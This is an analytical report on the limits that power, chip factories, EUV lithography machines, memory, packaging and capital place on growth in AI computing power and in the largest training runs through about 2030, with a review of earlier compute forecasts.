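Another option is to use chips made for games or phones, without converting any factories. Their rated computing power is large. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card launched in 2025 at $1,999, performs 838 trillion 8-bit whole-number operations per second, or 0.42 H100e. It costs about $4,700 per H100e, less than Google pays for a TPU7x, but runs at only half this speed in the 8-bit arithmetic suited to training. The AI circuits in an iPhone 16 perform about 35 trillion operations per second, so a billion such phones would have 18 million H100e, almost as much as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

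Very little of this could contribute to one large training run, and the first reason is memory. In the most common training method, each parameter takes up about 16 bytes, because the chips store the parameter itself, the latest correction to it and a record of earlier corrections. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B therefore needs about 6.5 terabytes. Storing that much would require 23 B300s, 203 gaming cards with 32 GB each or 810 phones with 8 GB each, before counting the intermediate results of the calculation.

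Splitting a model among so many devices means that they have to exchange data constantly. Each of the 203 cards would hold about 2 billion parameters and perform 12 billion operations per token. At 40% of its 16-bit peak, a card could process about 7,000 tokens per second. Llama 3.1 represents a token as 16,384 numbers, or 33 kilobytes in 16-bit. The card has to send that much forward to the next card and a correction of the same size back to the previous one:

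7,000 tokens per second × 2 × 33 kilobytes ≈ 460 megabytes per second

This is 3.7 gigabits per second. A home internet connection might upload 20 megabits per second, so the card would be idle more than 99% of the time. Sending less precise numbers could cut the traffic several-fold, but the connection would still be far too slow. In one of Nvidia's racks, each GPU can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others, about 2,000 times what this example requires, so developers can also split individual layers among chips.

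Putting the gaming cards in a data centre would solve the internet problem but not the others. A run would need many more devices, so it would also need more cables and have more frequent failures. An RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts, or about 1,370 watts per H100e, which is nearly three times the GB200's power draw per H100e.

Gaming cards are more useful for work that divides into small independent tasks, such as running a small model or testing an idea on one. They also need neither HBM nor CoWoS, so Nvidia can make more of them when both are sold out, though their memory comes from the same overstretched manufacturers. For large training runs, the wafers used for gaming cards would be more useful as datacenter chips. Nvidia makes its current gaming chips on the same process family as Blackwell, and a wafer of B300s provides more than twice as many H100e as a wafer of RTX 5090s. If Nvidia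 can get the memory and packaging, it can switch from gaming chips to B300s within its own share of TSMC's output, without taking wafers from phone makers.

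## Limits on growth to 2030 from power, factories and money

Converting existing production lines can raise AI chip output for another year or two. Growth beyond that needs new factories, new sources of electricity and enough money to pay for both.

### The 2024 estimate

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024, was the first full estimate of these limits. It covered four things that could stop training runs from growing: power, chips, training data and delays in passing results between chips. For each, the researchers made a cautious forecast for 2030 and calculated the largest run it would allow. Most of the inputs were uncertain, so they drew values at random from likely ranges and repeated the calculation many times.

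For power and chips, the study assumed that a run would last two to nine months and that one company could use 10 to 40% of the supply for it. The central share was 26%, because Google, the best-supplied company in early 2024, had about a third of the world's AI chips, and the study assumed that a company could use 80% of its chips for training. On the median path, a single run could use 100 million H100e. At 40% utilization, those chips would take about four and a half months to perform 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

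| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100e for one run | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays between chips | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The data limit follows from a common rule that a developer gets the best model for its computing budget with about 20 training tokens per parameter. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

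run FLOP = 6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens. The public web has around 500 trillion tokens of text, and images and video might triple the supply. That estimate is uncertain because nobody knows how much a language model can learn from images and video. The study left out AI-generated data, which could raise the limit.

Delays matter because a model learns from its data in batches and has to finish one batch before starting the next. For each batch, the chips exchange results in every layer of the model, which takes at least about 100 microseconds per layer. Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size the model learns little more from them. The limit that delays put on the size of training runs is far above the other limits.

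The study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first limit and chips the second. That is about 200 times the central estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

### How the assumptions have held up

The computing power added each year has grown slightly faster than the middle of the study's forecast range. The study expected the number of AI processors made each year to grow by 30 to 100% annually, and each new processor to be 44% faster than one made a year earlier. Together, these rates would multiply the computing power added each year by 1.9 to 2.9 annually. The actual figure since 2024 has been about 2.5. If one training run could use 100 million H100e, and this was 26% of the world's stock, the stock would be about 385 million H100e. It would reach that size in early 2029 if additions kept growing at the present rate.

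TSMC also expanded packaging a little faster than its 2024 plans, which implied about 87,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026. Current estimates are 90,000 to 130,000.

The power forecast was much too low. Based on utilities' plans, the study assumed that US data-centre capacity would grow 15% a year, from 40 GW to 90 GW in 2030. Other uses would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. But the world's AI chips already needed about 52 GW in late November 2026. If the United States had 72% of that, the same as its share of computing power, American AI data centres had about 37 GW, more than the 30 GW forecast for 2030. Even if this rough estimate is a quarter too high, they have reached the 2030 figure four years early.

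The assumed share for one run, by contrast, has been far too high. Astra used about 1.3% of the world's operational chips, a twentieth of the study's central assumption of 26%, and OpenAI uses about a tenth of the world's chips for all its work. If the largest run of 2030 also used 1.3%, the median chip supply would allow 4.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP instead of 9 × 10²⁹. This doesn't refute the study, which was estimating what a company could do, but a developer would have to give up most of its experiments and customers to get close to the assumed share.

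### Gigawatts and H100e

Estimates of power, factory output and cost are often given in gigawatts, so comparing them requires converting them to H100e. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 podcast interview that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 3-nanometre wafers. His firm's wafer estimates imply six or seven Rubins per wafer, or about 350,000 per gigawatt. At 8.8 H100e per chip, a gigawatt of Rubins is 3.1 million H100e, compared with about 1.2 million for a gigawatt of Blackwells.

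Later chips will do more with the same power. According to the 2024 study, AI chips' peak speed per watt had improved 1.28-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, a gigawatt of new chips would provide about 4.0 million H100e in 2028 and 6.5 million in 2030. These figures could easily be too low, because the step from Blackwell to Rubin was much larger than the historical trend. They also do not account for the roughly 30% difference between the power of the computing equipment and that of the whole site.

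### Electricity

The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in November 2026 that data centres' electricity use would double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies. AI accounts for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). AI's share of the increase is therefore about 375 terawatt-hours a year, or an average draw of 43 GW. If AI data centres use 70% of their capacity on average, they would need about 61 GW of new capacity in five years, or 12 GW a year. In 2030, 12 GW of new chips would provide about 80 million H100e.

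This is probably too low to be a ceiling. Growth in the operational stock in the first eleven months of 2026 already required about 22 GW. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reported that the IEA's outlook also lists 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 GW. The IEA was projecting electricity use under present policies, not the most that data centres could obtain.

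*3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of Patel's interview, is more optimistic and says the United States alone can add 20 GW a year. If the country keeps 72% of the world's AI computing power, this corresponds to 28 GW a year worldwide, or about 180 million H100e in 2030. The United States has built power plants at a similar speed before, adding a net 250 GW of gas-fired capacity between 2000 and 2010, or 25 GW a year.

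Power for a single training run is a separate problem, because the chips must be at one site or a few well-connected ones. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated in 2025 that the largest run of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW. Astra's 100,000 GPUs need about 0.3 GW, including cooling. The largest site now planned, Fairwater Wisconsin, will have about 2.7 GW in 2028, so a 4 GW run would need two sites of that size and a 16 GW run six.

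The 2024 study found that the links between such sites were unlikely to be the main obstacle. Light takes about 55 milliseconds to travel around an 11,000 km loop of optical fibre connecting the main US data centres. Each update of the model requires two trips, so a 300-day run could still make 240 million updates, enough for about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. The sites would also need to exchange far more data than a single network switch can carry, but developers can add switches and fibres at a modest cost compared with the chips.

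#### Can higher prices bring more power?

Electricity is cheap compared with the chips it runs. A gas-fired plant costs about $0.9 billion per gigawatt, or $2.5 billion with carbon-capture equipment, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that a gigawatt of AI data-centre capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, The Information reported. An AI company could therefore pay several times the normal price for a power plant without raising its total costs much. Companies can build gas and solar plants in less than two years. Google has already bought an energy company and put down deposits on turbines, Patel said.

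Money is less effective at speeding up the grid. According to the 2024 study, transmission lines take about ten years to build, new US power plants wait five years on average for a grid connection, and transformers can take two years to arrive. The IEA also warned of grid delays, and said planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceeded what the local grids could support. A company can avoid the queue by generating power on site, but it still needs turbines and, for gas, a pipeline.

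According to the study, expanding by more than about 100 GW would require an unprecedented effort. High prices can probably sustain additions of 20 to 30 GW a year, since data centres seem to have added about that much in 2026. Reaching 100 GW a year by 2030 looks very unlikely.

### New factories

Patel said that a chip factory takes two to three years to build, while a data centre takes less than one and Amazon has built some in eight months. In 2024, TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, said that customers had talked about needing three, five or even ten new factories for AI chips. A large 3-nanometre factory costs well over $20 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC founder says unnamed customers want 10 new fabs*. Ten would have cost over $200 billion, and TSMC's 2024 budget was $28 billion to $32 billion.

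TSMC spent about $100 billion in the three years before Patel's interview, some of it on factories that have yet to open. The research firm TechInsights counted 31 factories with the most advanced lithography machines, according to TechSpot's *EUV chip production will soon reach record levels of energy consumption*. Another 28 should open by the end of 2030. The factories vary in size and some make memory, so output won't necessarily almost double.

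TSMC's planned output gives a rough limit on additions of AI computing power in 2028. The company expects to process 210,000 3-nanometre wafers a month by mid-2027. If all of them went into Rubin systems, a year's output would be enough for 46 GW of systems, or about 140 million H100e. If additions grew 2.5-fold a year, they would reach 208 million H100e in 2028. To make up the difference, AI designers would also need about half of the world's 5-nanometre wafers or a large share of the new 2-nanometre lines. Patel said that the 2-nanometre process was so far suitable only for phone chips, but that AI chips would move to it later.

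Packaging looks less restrictive by then. If TSMC reaches its planned 260,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2028, and each wafer holds 15 Rubins, it could package about 410 million H100e a year. The limit from HBM falls between the two. SemiAnalysis's figures imply that the amount of HBM that customers wanted in 2026 would supply about 14 million Rubins, or 124 million H100e. The 2024 study cited forecasts that HBM would grow 45–60% a year, which would raise this to 260–320 million H100e in 2028. The true limits are probably lower, because newer chips tend to have more memory and larger packages.

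Wafer supply also limits growth over the longer run. AI computing power has grown partly because factories have shifted wafers from phone and PC chips to AI chips. Once AI chips use nearly all the advanced wafers, growth in yearly additions of computing power will depend on increases in wafer production and in the speed of the chips on each wafer. From 2014 to 2023, TSMC's capital spending grew 15% a year and its wafer capacity 8%. Epoch AI estimated that 50% annual growth in spending would raise capacity by 27% a year. With processors of the same size getting 44% faster each year, capacity growth of 8% to 27% would make additions grow 1.6-fold to 1.8-fold a year, well below the present 2.5-fold.

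### Lithography machines

New factories need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on a wafer. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier, and each machine costs $300 million to $400 million. Patel expects the supply of these machines to become the main limit on AI computing power by 2028 or 2029.

His argument starts with the number of times a machine must expose a wafer. A 3-nanometre wafer has about 70 patterned layers, 20 of which need EUV. The 55,000 wafers for a gigawatt of Rubins therefore need 1.1 million EUV exposures. Adding 6,000 5-nanometre wafers and 170,000 memory wafers raises the total to about 2 million. One machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

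75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 exposures a year

Patel rounded the result to 3.5 machines for each gigawatt of chips made per year. Chip makers had 250 to 300 machines in early 2026. He expected ASML to make about 70 that year, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade, bringing the total to about 700. If all of them were used to make AI chips, they could produce 200 GW of chips a year.

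A second estimate, from a weaker source, agrees with the conversion. Live in the Future's *ASML Just Announced 30% More EUV Capacity* calculated that 20 extra machines would produce 3 to 5 million more large processor dies a year. By Patel's figures, 20 machines are enough for 5.7 GW, or 2 million Rubins, which would contain 4 million such dies at two per Rubin.

ASML has since announced faster growth than Patel expected. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported in October that the company planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028. Both increases would take output from 70 machines to 91 in 2027 and 118 in 2028, more than Patel expected at the end of the decade. If output then stayed at 118, chip makers would have about 670 machines by the end of 2029, in time to make most of the chips sold in 2030. These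 machines could make enough chips for about 190 GW, or 1.3 billion H100e. If half the capacity went to phones, PCs and other products, about 630 million H100e would be left for AI.

ASML said that even with this expansion, its planned capacity would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, and it is considering expanding further (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). Some customers already want to place orders for 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*).

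#### Can higher prices bring more machines?

The economic case for expanding chip production is even stronger than the case for expanding power supply. Three and a half ASML machines cost about $1.2 billion, compared with up to $50 billion for the gigawatt of data-centre capacity they make possible. AI companies could pay ASML double with little effect on their total costs. They could also finance new chip factories in advance, which would give TSMC less reason to fear a slump.

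Patel replies that ASML cannot expand quickly on its own. The light source comes from its subsidiary Cymer in San Diego and the optics from the German company Carl Zeiss, and both have complex supply chains. Suppliers that have lived through several slumps are reluctant to build for a boom. In 2022, ASML aimed for capacity to make 90 EUV machines a year by 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030*, but Patel put output at about 70 in 2026. SemiAnalysis doubted at the time that there would be enough demand for 90, so the shortfall doesn't prove that ASML was unable to make them.

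The October announcement suggests that strong demand can raise output faster than Patel thought. But a supplier that starts expanding in 2027 may not deliver its first extra parts until 2028 or 2029. The chip maker must then install the finished machine, and an advanced wafer takes months to process. A decision made after 2027 would therefore have little effect on the number of chips sold by 2030.

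### Money

The largest cloud companies' capital spending rose from $241 billion in 2024 to $416 billion in 2025 and is expected to reach $777 billion in 2026, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Epoch AI estimated in May that total spending on AI chips and data centres would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion this year, almost 1% of the world's economic output.

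Spending sped up during 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Their combined plans for 2026 rose from about $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October. Microsoft lowered its own plan by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering data centre capacity, not because it was short of money.

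Until recently, these companies could pay for the buildings and chips with the cash their businesses generated. Epoch AI found that capital spending at the four companies and Oracle had grown about 70% a year since 2023, while cash from operations had grown 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than they took in, two quarters earlier than the trend implied for Google and a year earlier for Meta. Google's shortfall of $9.1 billion was partly due to a fine and the cost of stocking up on TPUs for sale. The four companies together still had $62 billion left over from the previous twelve months, down 70% from a year earlier.

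If spending kept growing 70% a year after 2026, it would reach $1.3 trillion in 2027 and $6.5 trillion in 2030. The analysts' consensus forecast in Vanguard's chart is about $1.1 trillion in 2027, followed by almost no growth, with $1.2 trillion in 2030.

These sums can be converted to H100e by assuming that the $777 billion in 2026 pays for the year's 33 million H100e. That comes to about $23,000 per H100e, which includes buildings and everything else the companies build but ignores other buyers. If computing power per dollar keeps growing at its historical rate of 30% a year, the spending in the consensus forecast would buy about 61 million H100e in 2027 and 150 million in 2030. Spending that grew 70% a year would buy about 800 million in 2030. If additions grew 2.5-fold a year, they would cost over $10 trillion in 2030.

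#### Can AI companies raise enough?

Investors will lend against future revenue when an established company shares the risk. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's new data centres, which the company announced when its annual revenue was under $9 billion. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPUs. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guaranteed most of this debt, which pays 5.75% interest. The unguaranteed part, which has a lower-priority claim, pays 8.5%. Five other companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of data centres, with Google covering some of the risk. The lenders and Broadcom hope to finance more than 20 GW this way by 2028. Together, the two loans imply a cost of up to $45 billion per gigawatt, close to Huang's figure.

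Demand also supports more spending. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the use of language models, measured in tokens, was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. By May, GPU rental prices had risen about 30% during the year, according to Epoch AI. Higher rents make each new data centre more profitable. The cloud companies can also raise money by selling shares. Alphabet, Google's parent, raised $85 billion this way, according to The Decoder.

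These examples show that AI companies can raise tens of billions of dollars, but growth to 2030 would require trillions each year. Guarantees from Broadcom and Google transfer the risk to companies that already depend on AI spending, so a single disappointing year could affect lenders, suppliers and customers at once. Spending $6.5 trillion would equal around 6% of today's world output. Epoch AI argues that once leading developers have absorbed most of the existing stock of computing power, the fastest growth among them, about fourfold a year, could continue only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Money is unlikely to be the main limit for the next year or two, but it may well be by 2030 unless AI revenue grows enormously.

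### Which limit comes first

The table converts each limit to the number of H100e that could be added in a year. All the figures are rough, and the factory plans don't extend to 2030.

| Limit | Assumption | 2028 (million H100e) | 2030 (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 12 GW a year, from the IEA's outlook | 50 | 80 |
| Money | Consensus forecast, $1.2 trillion in both years | 90 | 150 |
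| Power | 28 GW a year | 110 | 180 |
| 3-nanometre wafers | AI takes all of TSMC's planned output | 140 | – |
| Money | Spending grows 70% a year | 160 | 800 |
| HBM | Output grows 45 to 60% a year | 260–320 | – |
| Packaging | TSMC meets its 2028 target | 410 | – |
| EUV machines | Half the capacity goes to AI | 250 | 630 |
| EUV machines | All the capacity goes to AI | 500 | 1,300 |
| *For comparison* | *Additions grow 2.5-fold a year* | *210* | *1,300* |

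For now, 3-nanometre wafers and HBM are the tightest limits. If capital spending then levels off as analysts expect, money becomes the limit as early as 2027, when it would buy 61 million H100e, not the 83 million needed for 2.5-fold growth. Additions would grow only about 1.5-fold a year from 2026 to 2030. Power would limit this growth if only 12 GW were added each year, but not if 28 GW were.

If spending keeps growing at 70% a year, power at 28 GW a year would limit growth first in 2028, closely followed by the supply of 3-nanometre wafers. This order is uncertain because, if chips' efficiency improves 1.6-fold a year, roughly the pace from Blackwell to Rubin, 28 GW would support about 140 million H100e in 2028, the same number as the wafers would. By 2030, the same power would support about 360 million, still less than half of what that spending could buy.

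Lithography will be the first limit on growth only if AI companies find both trillions of dollars and around 100 GW of new power a year. Patel expects both to be available, so he ranks ASML as the main limit. Enverus, an energy-data company, argues that capital can expand power supply but cannot quickly add advanced wafers. They are probably right that EUV machines are the hardest to add quickly, but by 2030 chip makers will have enough of them for several times the output that the consensus spending forecast would pay for.

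## Forecasts for the stock and the largest run to 2036

Forecasters have been predicting limits to the growth of training runs since 2018, when the largest run to date had used about one six-thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra. Most started from a trend of fast growth and asked when money or chips would run out.

### Early forecasts and what happened

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the computing used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go, used 300,000 times as much as AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom. OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years, partly because companies used most of their chips for inference and could move some of them to training. The hardware for the largest runs also cost only a few million dollars,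 while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. But the computing used was growing more than tenfold a year, and at that rate the hardware for the largest run would go from $5 million to $1 trillion in about five years if the price of computing stayed the same.

Two months later, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated how long budgets could keep up with the trend. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million and allowed for falling hardware prices. A company willing to spend $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the yearly research budget of Google or Amazon at the time, could stay on the trend for 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could stay on it for five to six years if it spent 1% of GDP, as it had on the Manhattan Project. Specialized hardware that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add three or four years. The trend therefore had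 to end within 3.5 to 10 years, and Carey stressed that it might end sooner.

OpenAI's trend ended almost immediately. According to *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, the computing used by the largest run less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, whereas the trend implied about ten doublings. GPT-3 used only about twice as much computing as AlphaGo Zero. Budgets can't have caused the slowdown, because the record run still cost millions of dollars, far below Carey's $20 billion ceiling for a company.

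Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, extended the same trend and found three limits. The first was cost. A run on the trend would have cost over $450 million at the end of 2021 and more than US GDP by June 2026, or by May 2027 if computing per dollar doubled every two years. The second was the supply of chips. They estimated that 35 million AI processors reached data centres each year, and calculated that by December 2025 a single run would need all of them for three years. The third was traffic between processors, which some experts thought might prevent developers from using many more chips at once.

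Lohn and Musser were right that the trend could not last and might already have ended. If it had continued as they described it, a record run in September 2026 would have used about 10³¹ FLOP, ten thousand times the central estimate for Astra. The estimated cost of Grok 4 in 2025, $490 million, was about what the trend implied for a record run in 2021.

Lohn and Musser's individual limits were less accurate. Their chip estimate was far too high, as they suspected, since companies sold only about 2 million AI chips in the third quarter of 2025. Traffic between processors did not stop developers from using more of them. One of the largest models of 2021 used 4,480 GPUs, and Astra used more than 100,000. They also expected progress to depend less on computing, but the largest runs have kept growing by almost 4× a year since GPT-3.

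One of their estimates was quite accurate. They calculated that a model 100 times the size of GPT-3, which they called GPT-4, would need at least 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost about $200 million. OpenAI's actual GPT-4 used about half that much computing.

These forecasts gave confident dates because demand was growing so fast. When demand grows more than tenfold a year, even a tenfold error in the estimated supply of chips moves the date by only about a year. But such fast growth was also fragile, and none of the calculations could show how fast demand would grow once the trend ended.

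### How models treat the run's share

Later models calculate the size of the largest run from spending, hardware prices and the supply of chips. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines, known as Bio Anchors, took the simplest approach. As *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* describes it, runs grow because hardware improves at a steady rate and developers spend more. Spending on the largest run rises to about $200 billion and then grows only 3% a year. Because computing per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, the run then grows about 1.36× a year. The calculation doesn't include the world's stock of chips, so it can forecast a run that needs more chips than exist.

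Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, added the supply of chips:

spending on the largest run = world spending on computing × fraction used by the run

Davidson guessed that world spending would double every three years. In 2023, the share of computing power used by the largest training run still had room to grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold, but he expected that room to shrink to 10- to 100-fold by 2030. In his forecast, the share rises quickly to about 10% over a few years once companies and governments "wake up" to the value of AI. After that, the largest run can grow only as fast as spending and technology allow.

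The report gives two rates for the rise in this fraction, "3X per year" and a growth rate of 72%. Davidson uses continuous rates, so 72% means a factor of e^0.72, or about 2.1 a year. The rest of the calculation fits this lower figure. With better algorithms counted as extra computing, the largest run grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year while the fraction is rising and by 0.4 afterward. The difference of 0.3 comes from the rising fraction and equals a factor of 2.0 a year.

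Neither rate matches the chip share, which has stayed between 1% and about 2% since 2020. But Davidson's fraction covers all of the world's chips, including those in phones and PCs. When TSMC moves wafers from phones to AI, a run can use a larger part of the world's chips while its share of the AI stock stays the same. Some of the growth he expected has probably happened this way. Moving wafers to AI also let spending on AI chips grow much faster than the 26% a year he assumed for computing as a whole.

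Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of the whole economy. Investment in chips and research makes AI more capable, AI automates work, and the extra output pays for more investment. The model divides the stock between training and inference in whatever way gives people the most to consume over time. Its rule for the largest run is:

yearly growth of the largest run = all the effective compute used for training that year

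Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The rule treats all training worldwide as one run that never ends. Epoch AI defends this by arguing that developers already train in many overlapping stages, and that the latest additions matter most when the total is growing fast.

GATE's simplification is too strong for forecasting single runs. If half the stock did training, the year share of GATE's largest run would be 50%, more than 100 times Astra's. Most of that gap comes from competing developers and experiments, which GATE leaves out. Its "largest run" is therefore closer to the world total for training than to the training run of any model a developer might release. GATE is more useful for studying how fast the stock could grow, because it includes the rising cost of expanding factories quickly.

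### Recent forecasts checked against the stock

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, is the most detailed public forecast of the stock from before the current boom in data-centre construction. Dean multiplied growth in the silicon area of AI chips by growth in speed per unit area, and expected the stock to grow 2.25× a year.

| | Forecast in April 2025 | Current estimate |
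|---|---|---|
| Stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 million H100e | 6.7 million |
| Stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million |
| Stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | about 53 million |
| Additions in 2025 | 11 million | 13.3 million |
| Spending in 2026 | $600 billion | $777 billion |
| Power for all AI chips, end of 2026 | 29 GW | more than 52 GW |

Dean's forecast for the end of 2025 was only 10% too low, partly because it started with too many chips, which offset its underestimate of growth. The 2026 forecast will probably be about a quarter too low. The power forecast was much further off. Dean expected about 0.7 kW per H100e, but the roughly 39 million H100e running in late November 2026 needed about 52 GW, or 1.3 kW each.

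Dean also thought a wafer shortage was "very unlikely" to limit AI chip production through 2027, because the chips would need at most 40% of TSMC's combined 5- and 3-nanometre capacity. That percentage may still prove about right, but Dean was wrong to treat the two processes as one supply, because the newest chips all need 3-nanometre wafers.

Dean's forecast for the leading developer's share of the stock looks reasonable so far. He expected the share to rise from about 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027. OpenAI had about 11% of the operational stock at the end of 2025 and will probably have 10 to 14% at the end of 2026, so it would have to gain share faster in 2027 to reach 20%.

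A question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028?* (2025), had an estimate of 64.8 million H100e from only three contributors. At the present rate of growth, the stock will pass that figure in early 2027.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* extends further into the future and measures the stock in gigawatts. It projects that yearly growth in AI computing will slow from 2.2× to 1.25× by 2031 because of shortages, mainly of lithography machines. Even so, capacity would rise from 30 GW at the beginning of 2026 to about 370 GW in 2031. Half the output of the world's lithography machines would be enough for this. Funding is more doubtful, because the additions would cost about $15 trillion over six years at $45 billion per gigawatt, and the analysts' forecasts of capital spending imply less than half of that.

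### What OpenAI's spending plans imply

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used OpenAI's projection of its spending on computing to 2030, as reported in the press. They converted the dollars to FLOP by assuming that hardware prices would keep improving at their 2018–2025 rate. In the resulting forecast, OpenAI's computing grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows.

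They mainly wanted to know how a slowdown would affect AI progress. They measured progress by time horizon, which the evaluation group METR defines as the length of the software tasks, measured by how long they take people, that an AI agent completes with a given reliability. The horizon at 50% reliability had doubled every seven months since 2019, and OpenAI's computing power for research had grown at nearly the same rate.

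In their model, time horizon depends on training computing and on algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need computing. If training and experiments keep their shares of the research budget, this leads to a simple proportion:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × future computing growth ÷ past computing growth

The growth rates here are continuous, so halving the growth rate of computing doubles the time it takes the horizon to double. Under OpenAI's projection, AI that succeeds at one-month tasks 50% of the time arrives in 2033, four years later than on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown.

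As a test, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models within each family share the same algorithms. Time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families. This fits the model, but two families provide little evidence, and the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

The calculation assumes that better algorithms require more computing for experiments, which is disputed. If AI systems could do the work of many researchers and find improvements without more chips, progress could speed up even while the stock grew slowly. The calculation explicitly excludes this possibility, so its delays are better read as the effect of a slowdown if computing remains the bottleneck.

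### How long a run can outgrow the stock

A run can grow faster than the stock only while its share rises. Suppose the run grows by a factor of *a* each year and the stock by a factor of *b*. After *t* years, the present share has been multiplied by (*a* ÷ *b*)^*t*. Setting the result equal to the largest possible share and taking logarithms gives the time left:

years = ln(maximum share ÷ present share) ÷ ln(run growth ÷ stock growth)

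The table starts from Astra's chip share of about 1.3% and assumes that the length and utilization of runs stay the same.

| Run growth per year | Stock growth per year | Maximum chip share | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 2.5× | 5% | 1.9 |
| 5× | 2.5× | 20% | 3.9 |
| 5× | 2.5× | 80% | 5.9 |
| 3.8× | 2.5× | 20% | 6.5 |
| 5× | 1.5× | 20% | 2.3 |
| 2.5× | 2.5× | any | no limit |

A maximum share of 5% of the world's AI computing power is about what OpenAI could have reached at the end of 2025 by putting all its research chips into one training run. A developer with 40% of the world's chips could reach 20% by using half of them in one run.

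When runs reach the maximum share of the stock depends more on growth rates than on the maximum itself. Raising the maximum 16-fold, from 5% to 80%, delays the limit by only four years if the largest run's share of the stock doubles each year. If the stock's growth fell to 1.5× a year while developers tried to keep runs growing 5× a year, the time to reach 20% would drop from 3.9 years to 2.3. A slump in chip production would therefore limit large runs sooner than one would estimate from the production figures alone.

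Longer runs delay the point at which the stock limits the largest run. Extending a run from 120 days to 8.6 months, the best length on Epoch AI's assumptions, makes it 2.2 times as large with the same chips. If the largest run grows 5× a year and the stock grows 2.5×, that adds 1.1 years. Better utilization also adds time, but only once.

The table does not predict that the share will rise. Between GPT-3 and Astra, it hardly did.

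### Two developers with most of the world's chips

Josh You of Epoch AI applied the same reasoning to whole companies in May 2026. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their own stock every year while the world's stock triples, their share grows by a third each year. It doubles in about 2.5 years and reaches roughly 80% within five.

If more developers grow at this pace, they can outgrow the stock for less time. The five largest had about 38% of the operational stock at the end of 2025. If their combined share grew by a third each year, it would reach 80% in 2.6 years.

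The illustration was reasonable when You published it, because OpenAI had been quadrupling its computing power every year. The company also expected "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027. If that meant 12 GW, its power capacity would grow 2.5× a year from the end of 2025, and its computing power would grow faster.

OpenAI and Anthropic had about 18% of the operational stock at the end of 2025. If their share grew by a third in 2026, as in the illustration, it would reach 24%, but estimates for the end of the year put it at 17 to 21%. One year is too short to show that their growth has permanently slowed to the stock's rate, but it makes a share of 80% by 2031 look less likely.

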